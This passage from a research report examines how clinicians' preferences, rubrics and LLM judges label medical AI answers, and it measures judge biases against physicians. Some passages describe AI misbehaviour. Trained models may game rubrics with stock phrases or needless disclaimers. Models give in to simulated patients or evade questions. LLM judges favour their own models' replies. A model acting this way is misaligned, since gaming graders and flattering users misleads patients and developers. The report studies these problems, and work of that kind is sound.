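| BioMed-VITAL without clinicians' preferences | 64.2 |
| With clinician-chosen examples in the prompt | 65.7 |
| With the selection model | 66.3 |
| With both | 68.6 |

The clinicians' preferences added 4.5 points, less than the 6.2 from other changes. That is a good improvement for a small number of labels, if the scores are reliable. But GPT-4V generated the training data, supplied most of the labels and graded the final answers, so some of the improvement may reflect GPT-4V's biases.

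### Sending only some pairs to people

Cui and colleagues chose a varied sample for the clinicians to label. Routing instead sends people the pairs where a human label is likely to help most. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues use a predictor to find those pairs and leave the rest to a language model.

*RLTHF* (2025) uses a reward model to choose which pairs people label. A language model first labels every pair, and the reward model learns from those labels. The distribution of the reward model's scores then indicates which pairs were probably hard for the language model to label. People label those pairs, and the cycle repeats. *RLTHF* reports matching the quality of fully human labels with a small fraction of the human effort, though not on medical data.

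In medicine, the hardest pairs may be a poor use of a physician's time. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagree most often on borderline answers, so one physician's label on such a pair may be little better than chance. Sending physicians only the difficult pairs also misses those where the language model is confident and wrong. If it consistently prefers a fluent answer with a dangerous dose, the reward model learns the same preference without any sign of an error. A developer could protect against this by also sending physicians a random sample of pairs and any pair that mentions a high-risk drug or symptom.

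### What a rubric costs

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) measured how long rubrics take to write. The company Canvas Medical paid 20 clinicians to write them for clinical notes that its own software produced. An accepted rubric took 17.7 minutes on average, including the time spent on rejected ones, and cost $29.50 at $100 an hour. It typically had five criteria, so each criterion cost about $6, slightly more than the $5 for one reading of a pair in the earlier illustration.

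However, a criterion is much cheaper per use. Shah and colleagues tested seven versions of the software, each of which wrote ten notes per case, so each rubric was used to score 70 notes, at a cost of 42 cents of a clinician's time per note.

Rubrics save less money in preference training because it needs many different questions. A rubric for each of the illustrative hospital's 10,000 questions would cost $295,000, about the same as two rounds of labelling when the cost of unusable pairs is included. The rubrics would be cheaper from the third round on, or sooner if the hospital wanted several pairs per question.

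Developers can reduce the cost by reusing criteria across questions. For *Health-SCORE*, Yang and colleagues grouped similar HealthBench criteria and distilled them into 29 general ones, such as staying faithful to the patient's data. A language model selects the criteria that suit each question. Models trained on the selected criteria did about as well on HealthBench's own rubrics as models trained on the physicians' original criteria. Selection was essential for small models. Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 on health-data tasks with selected criteria and 0.051 with all 29.

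A language model can also write the rubrics, for about 2 cents each in Shah and colleagues' experiment. They ranked the ten notes for each case by each rubric and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For the first four versions of the software, rankings from two clinicians' rubrics agreed more closely (0.47 to 0.57) than rankings from a clinician's rubric and the model's (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three, agreement between clinician and model (0.42 to 0.46) was at least as high as agreement between clinicians (0.38 to 0.43). The notes had improved by then, and most scored so highly that the clinicians' rubrics distinguished less between them.

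A tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put about 71% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. That is close to the 70.8% raw agreement between the two Hippocrates doctors. When physicians write criteria separately, their disagreements can appear in the rubrics instead of the labels.

A cheaper way to get some of a physician's reasoning is to have them mark the passages they like and dislike when they choose between two answers. In a non-medical experiment in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers and 455 seconds to both choose and mark passages. Marking added only 9%, probably because reading takes most of the time.

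### Faults that nobody listed

A rubric can penalise only the faults its author thought of. The four criteria for the haemophilia patient don't mention aspirin, so an answer that called for help, mentioned fluids, gave the right dose and then recommended aspirin would get full marks under HealthBench's formula. ProMedical's veto would apply only if its safety criteria covered that advice. A physician comparing two whole answers, or even a pairwise judge like AutoMOOVE, might notice the fault.

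Training makes these gaps more serious because it rewards a model for exploiting them. Yang and colleagues warn that a model might learn stock phrases, add too many disclaimers or focus on whatever the grader detects most easily, while neglecting something important that the rubric omits.

Separate criteria also handle trade-offs poorly. One criterion may reward a full list of possible diagnoses and another a clear recommendation, but a frightened patient may need a short answer that leaves out some diagnoses to make the recommendation clearer. The right balance depends on the whole answer, and fixed points for each criterion can't easily capture it. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that most systems still use a weighted sum. Vague criteria leave room for graders to judge the balance, but graders then interpret the criteria differently.

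Shah and colleagues used a few whole-answer comparisons to catch rubrics that failed to capture the judgement of the clinicians who wrote them. Before writing a rubric, each clinician picked the best and worst of three to five notes. A language model then used the rubric to score both notes three times, and the rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score beat the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. The others may have failed because the clinician left out or misweighted whatever decided the choice, or because the model misread the criteria. Repeating this check on each new model's answers would require physicians to read a few more answers, but it would give them a chance to spot faults that earlier models never made.

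## Where machine labels depart from physicians' judgements

An LLM judge can agree with physicians on 80% of preference pairs and still produce harmful labels, if its errors on the other 20% all favour the same kind of answer. Most studies report only how often judges and physicians agree, and by that measure judges often do well. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026 and collected the agreement figures that they could compare:

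| Measure of agreement with experts | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

Each row draws on fewer than one in ten of the studies, and the review gives no total for how many checked their judge against people. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, counted this for a smaller set of 49 studies. Thirty-six involved human experts (a median of three), and the other 13 involved none. Only 13 of the 49 tested their judge for any kind of bias. Judges compared pairs of answers in seven studies, and only three studies used a judge's verdicts to train a model, so most of this evidence comes from grading finished systems.

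How agreement with experts is measured can change the result a lot. In the larger review, one judge of medical summaries matched at least one expert on 83% of items but the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one expert is easy when experts disagree, because if two of them pick different answers from a pair, a judge that picks either answer matches one of them.

Even near-perfect agreement can hide an error in one direction. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models give in to simulated patients in emergency care. Two physicians and a panel of three LLM judges labelled 95 conversations. The panel's kappa with the two physicians on whether the model had given in was 0.957 and 0.936, and the physicians' kappa with each other was also 0.936. But one physician found 5 conversations in which the model had avoided the issue and the other found 10, while the panel found none. The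 panel labelled 53 conversations as appropriate refusals, more than either physician did. A developer who used the panel's labels to reward appropriate refusals could train a model to avoid the issue.

### Random and consistent errors over 10,000 pairs

Suppose physicians would prefer the short answer in 6,000 of 10,000 pairs, each with one long and one short answer. A judge that mislabels a fifth of the pairs at random wrongly picks the long answer in 1,200 and the short answer in 800. Most of these errors cancel out, so long answers gain only 400 wins. If a biased judge also mislabels 2,000 pairs, but always in favor of the long answer, long answers gain 2,000 wins.

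| Who labels the pairs | Wins for the long answer | Raw agreement with physicians | Kappa | Long answers after training, in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 4,000 | – | – | 2% |
| Careless judge | 4,400 | 80% | 0.59 | 8% |
| Biased judge | 6,000 | 80% | 0.62 | 98% |

The biased judge has the higher kappa, yet its labels reverse the physicians' preference.

The last column comes from the ideal solution that RLHF and DPO both aim for. If length is all that training picks up from the labels, and long answers win a share $p$ of the pairs, that solution multiplies the odds of a long answer by

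$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $p$ at 0.6, the odds of a long answer are multiplied by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that wrote long answers half the time would now write them 98% of the time. Real answers differ in more than length, and real training usually stops well short of this solution, but the calculation shows how a modest preference in the labels can make a model behave the same way almost every time. At Peking University, GPT-4's preference for replies that gave advice produced a model that asked about even fewer symptoms than before.

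Collecting more pairs doesn't fix the bias. With 10,000 pairs, the careless judge's count varies by chance by about 40 in either direction (one standard deviation). With a million pairs, that variation is negligible relative to the total, but the biased judge's figure is still 60%. Random errors still pull every preference towards an even split, however many pairs are collected, but they can't reverse one unless the judge is wrong more than half the time.

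### Leniency towards confident answers

In medicine, it is particularly dangerous for a judge to approve a confident answer when the patient hasn't supplied enough information. Afrasyab (2026), a physician, tested this in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and having four models reply to what was left. A reply passed if it acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. The same four models then judged all 200 replies.

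Two independent clinicians labelled 50 of the replies without seeing the judges' verdicts or knowing which model had written them. One clinician passed 52% and the other 70%. In the table, "too lenient" means the judge passed a reply the clinician failed, and "too strict" means the opposite.

| Judge | Replies passed | Against the stricter clinician: too lenient, too strict | Against the other clinician: too lenient, too strict |
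|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 17, 1 | 9, 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 16, 2 | 8, 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 12, 2 | 8, 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 9, 2 | 5, 7 |

All four judges passed significantly more replies than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. Whether the judges are too lenient therefore depends partly on which clinician is right, and the kappa between the two clinicians was just 0.47.

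Kappa does not show the direction of these errors. GPT-5.5 has a kappa of 0.26 with the stricter clinician, and Gemini has a kappa of 0.27 with the more lenient one. But GPT-5.5 is more lenient than the clinician in 17 of its 18 disagreements, while Gemini's 15 are split almost evenly between lenient and strict. As training labels, Gemini's errors would behave much more like the careless judge's.

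The deletions were crude. They produced 33 different prompts in the clinicians' sample, of which 24 broke off in the middle of a word and 14 could still be answered. On the 28 replies where Afrasyab judged that important clinical information really was missing, however, the gap between the judges and the majority of the human raters grew from 21 points to 29. (Afrasyab was the third rater, and agreed with the stricter clinician on 47 of the 50 replies.)

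These judges' leniency can affect preference labels because it concerned a particular fault. Leniency applied equally to every answer would cancel out when a judge compared two of them. Suppose one reply asks which dose the patient takes and another guesses. A judge that rates both acceptable has to choose on other grounds, and the guess may look more complete.

A model's leniency can vary from task to task, so a developer can't measure it once and apply the same correction everywhere. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini with physicians on five clinical tasks. GPT-5 was the most generous of the three models on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but on the Landmark Diagnostic Cases the scores it gave averaged 59%, 15 points below the physicians' scores. In one task, Claude agreed with physicians on 82% of scores,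 while physicians agreed with each other on 77%. On the Landmark cases, however, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time. No model matched the physicians' agreement with each other on all five tasks.

### Favouring a related model's answers

Afrasyab's design also shows whether judges favour their own answers. GPT-5.5 passed 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges passed an average of 70% of them. But GPT-5.5's pass rate for other replies was also about 5 points higher than the other judges', which leaves about 11 of the 16 points as favouritism. The same calculation gives 11 points for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Claude.

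Afrasyab tested the overall pattern by comparing the real pairing of judges and models with every other way of assigning one "own" judge to each model. Of the 24 possible pairings, the real one showed the strongest favouritism, which gives a p-value of 1/24, or 0.04, the smallest this test can produce. The effect for GPT-5.5 alone was not statistically significant. Each company also contributed only one model, so a judge may favour a familiar style of writing, whoever produced it.

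Even a weak effect can change a conclusion. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it found 14% of its own replies unjustifiably confident and came second of the four models. The other three judges put the rate at 30%, which placed it third. The same bias could affect preference data. Hippocrates probably had about 10,000 pairs in which GPT-4 judged an answer by ChatGPT, and a shift of 10 percentage points towards ChatGPT would change about 1,000 of those labels.

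A judge can mislead a developer even if it doesn't favour a related model. Li, Akhtar and colleagues point out that two models from one family are likely to have the same gaps in their knowledge, so the judge may miss the other model's errors. Of their 49 studies, 27 used only GPT models as judges.

### One set of values applied to every case

Some medical choices, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will, have no single right answer. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 such cases with the help of a language model. Each case has two medically reasonable recommendations that favour different values, such as respecting the patient's wishes or preventing harm. Two physicians had to approve each case, and they rejected 60 of 110 candidates. Twenty-five physicians then chose a recommendation in every case,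 and 12 language models answered each case ten times.

The physicians often disagreed (Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.244). In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Models also didn't vary their answers more on the cases that divided physicians. The average correlation between model consistency and physician agreement was practically zero.

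This comparison is imperfect because each physician answered only once, and a physician asked ten times might be just as consistent as a model. The models also differed in the values they favoured, and most fell within the range of the individual physicians. A single model thus resembles one physician with firm opinions, so it is a poor substitute for 25 physicians.

On the median case, the physicians split about 18 to 7. Their votes would give a soft label of 0.72, and a reward model would learn to score the more popular option 0.94 points higher. A single language model would usually give the same answer each time the developer asked, so its label would be 1 or 0. Asking several models might restore some of the variety, but their votes might not split in the same proportions as the physicians'.

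Using different models may not add much variety to the labels for everyday conversations. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared small open models with 33 computer science students on 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public data. Weighted kappa was 0.75 for one pair of models and above 0.8 for every other pair tested, but only about 0.4 between students.

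### How much better the preferred answer is

The students also recorded whether their preferred answer was a little better or much better. To get comparable labels from the models, Dsouza and Kovatchev measured how predictable each answer was to each model. They treated the more predictable answer as the preferred one, and a bigger difference in predictability as a stronger preference. These labels agreed moderately with the students' on which answer was better, but poorly on how much better it was.

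Basic DPO does not use the strength of a preference, so this error would do no harm there. It would matter to a developer who trains on soft labels or keeps only the pairs with a clear winner, because the judge's estimate of the margin then determines how much each pair influences training.

The models were also poor at identifying difficult pairs. Pairs on which two models strongly disagreed were almost never the ones that divided the students, with an overlap below 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sending people only the pairs on which models disagree could therefore miss most of the pairs that people find difficult. But the task wasn't medical, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. Asking the models directly for a verdict worked even worse (correlations with the students' labels of 0.2 to 0.25 at best), which suggests that much of the problem was the models' limited ability.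 Current models may do considerably better.

### Why three comparisons reach different verdicts

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite three studies that seem to contradict one another. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that LLM judges and people agreed closely on summaries of clinical records. Shi and colleagues (2026) found that ratings by more than 400 physicians on real cases from several centres differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators.

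The third study's results fall between those of the other two. *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2025) used questions that community health workers in Rwanda had asked while caring for patients. Six clinicians and five LLM judges scored human and machine answers on 11 criteria. The best LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.1, was equivalent to the clinicians on only four criteria. GPT-5 was consistently too critical and a Gemini model too lenient.

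Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. A judge can check a summary against the record, but judging advice takes knowledge of medicine and of what is possible in a particular clinic. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found the same pattern across their review, with agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. Physicians also agree less with each other on the harder tasks, which limits how well any judge can do. Li, Li and colleagues note that language also made a difference in the Rwandan study, where the judges did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English.

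A study's conclusion about a judge can also depend on whether it measures correlation or tests for equivalent scores. If a judge scores every answer exactly one point higher than a physician does, their scores correlate perfectly but never match. Correlation is more relevant for preference labels, since a constant extra point doesn't change which answer wins.

Even for one task, a single verdict on the reliability of model judges can be misleading. Li, Li and colleagues cite another study of clinical summaries, by Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in which judges were unreliable at detecting invented facts. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites work in which five open models judged answers to 270 medical questions on eight aspects of safety. Their raw agreement with human annotators ranged from 68% to 99%.

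### Physicians have consistent biases too

A machine label that differs from physicians' labels isn't necessarily wrong. Afrasyab's two clinicians differed by 18 points in how many replies they passed, so a developer who hired only one of them would build that person's standard into the whole dataset. The survey by Brooks and colleagues suggests that physicians may share a taste for polished text. Physicians can also adopt a machine's errors. Bokov and colleagues cite an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice didn't solve the problem.

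This is a good argument against treating any one physician's judgement as correct. It is a weaker argument for using a single model, because individual physicians' biases partly cancel when many of them label the data. Biases that most physicians share don't cancel, and in that respect physicians are no better than a model.

One advantage of machine judges is that their biases are cheap to measure. To test for length bias, a developer can shorten the winning answer in 1,000 pairs without changing its medical content, run the judge again and count how many verdicts change. This costs $8 at Hippocrates's price of 0.8 cents a label. Physicians would charge $5,000 for the same readings at $5 each, and they might recognise pairs they had already judged.

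### What the remedies achieve

A developer can easily correct for position bias by swapping the answers and running the judge again, but other biases are harder to remove. AutoMOOVE's main judge, for example, showed only a small length effect in its comparison with MedGemma but missed half of the factual errors in a separate audit.

Adding more judges is a popular remedy with modest results. In the Rwandan study, combining the judges into juries brought them level with clinicians on only one more criterion. Afrasyab tried several ways of combining the four judges' verdicts and compared each with the stricter clinician:

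| Rule for passing a reply | Kappa | Too lenient | Too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.26 | 17 | 1 |
| At least two of four judges pass it | 0.30 | 16 | 1 |
| At least three of four pass it | 0.39 | 12 | 3 |
| All four pass it | 0.56 | 8 | 3 |
| Grok alone | 0.55 | 9 | 2 |

Requiring all four judges to pass a reply halved the lenient errors, but using only the strictest judge reduced them almost as much. With 50 replies, the differences between the kappas are uncertain. Requiring unanimity also helps only if the stricter clinician is right. Judged against the more lenient clinician, the unanimous rule wrongly failed nine replies and had a kappa of 0.38, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.40. The stricter clinician still rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four judges had passed.

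Changing the prompt can also change how strictly a judge marks. Li, Li and colleagues describe a medical examiner built on a language model that marked leniently until it was instructed to be stricter. For preference labels, such an instruction helps only if it makes the judge stricter about the right faults.

Bokov and colleagues tried to correct the faults by tuning a judge's instructions separately for each criterion. Six physicians scored each criterion from 0 to 3 for machine-written second opinions on 110 difficult published cases. An automated search tried hundreds of short instructions for the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept those that brought its scores closest to the physicians' on 80 of the cases. On the other 30 cases, the judge's average error was 0.78 points with these extra instructions and 0.86 without them.

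The results differed widely between criteria, which the average does not show. The error on factual accuracy fell from 1.22 with the best starting instruction to 0.63, and the error on treatment plans fell from 0.89 to 0.50. The error on the quality of the final conclusion stayed at 1.67, more than half the length of the scale. The error on safety rose slightly, from 1.00 to 1.07, so a developer who used this judge would still need physicians to check the answers for danger.
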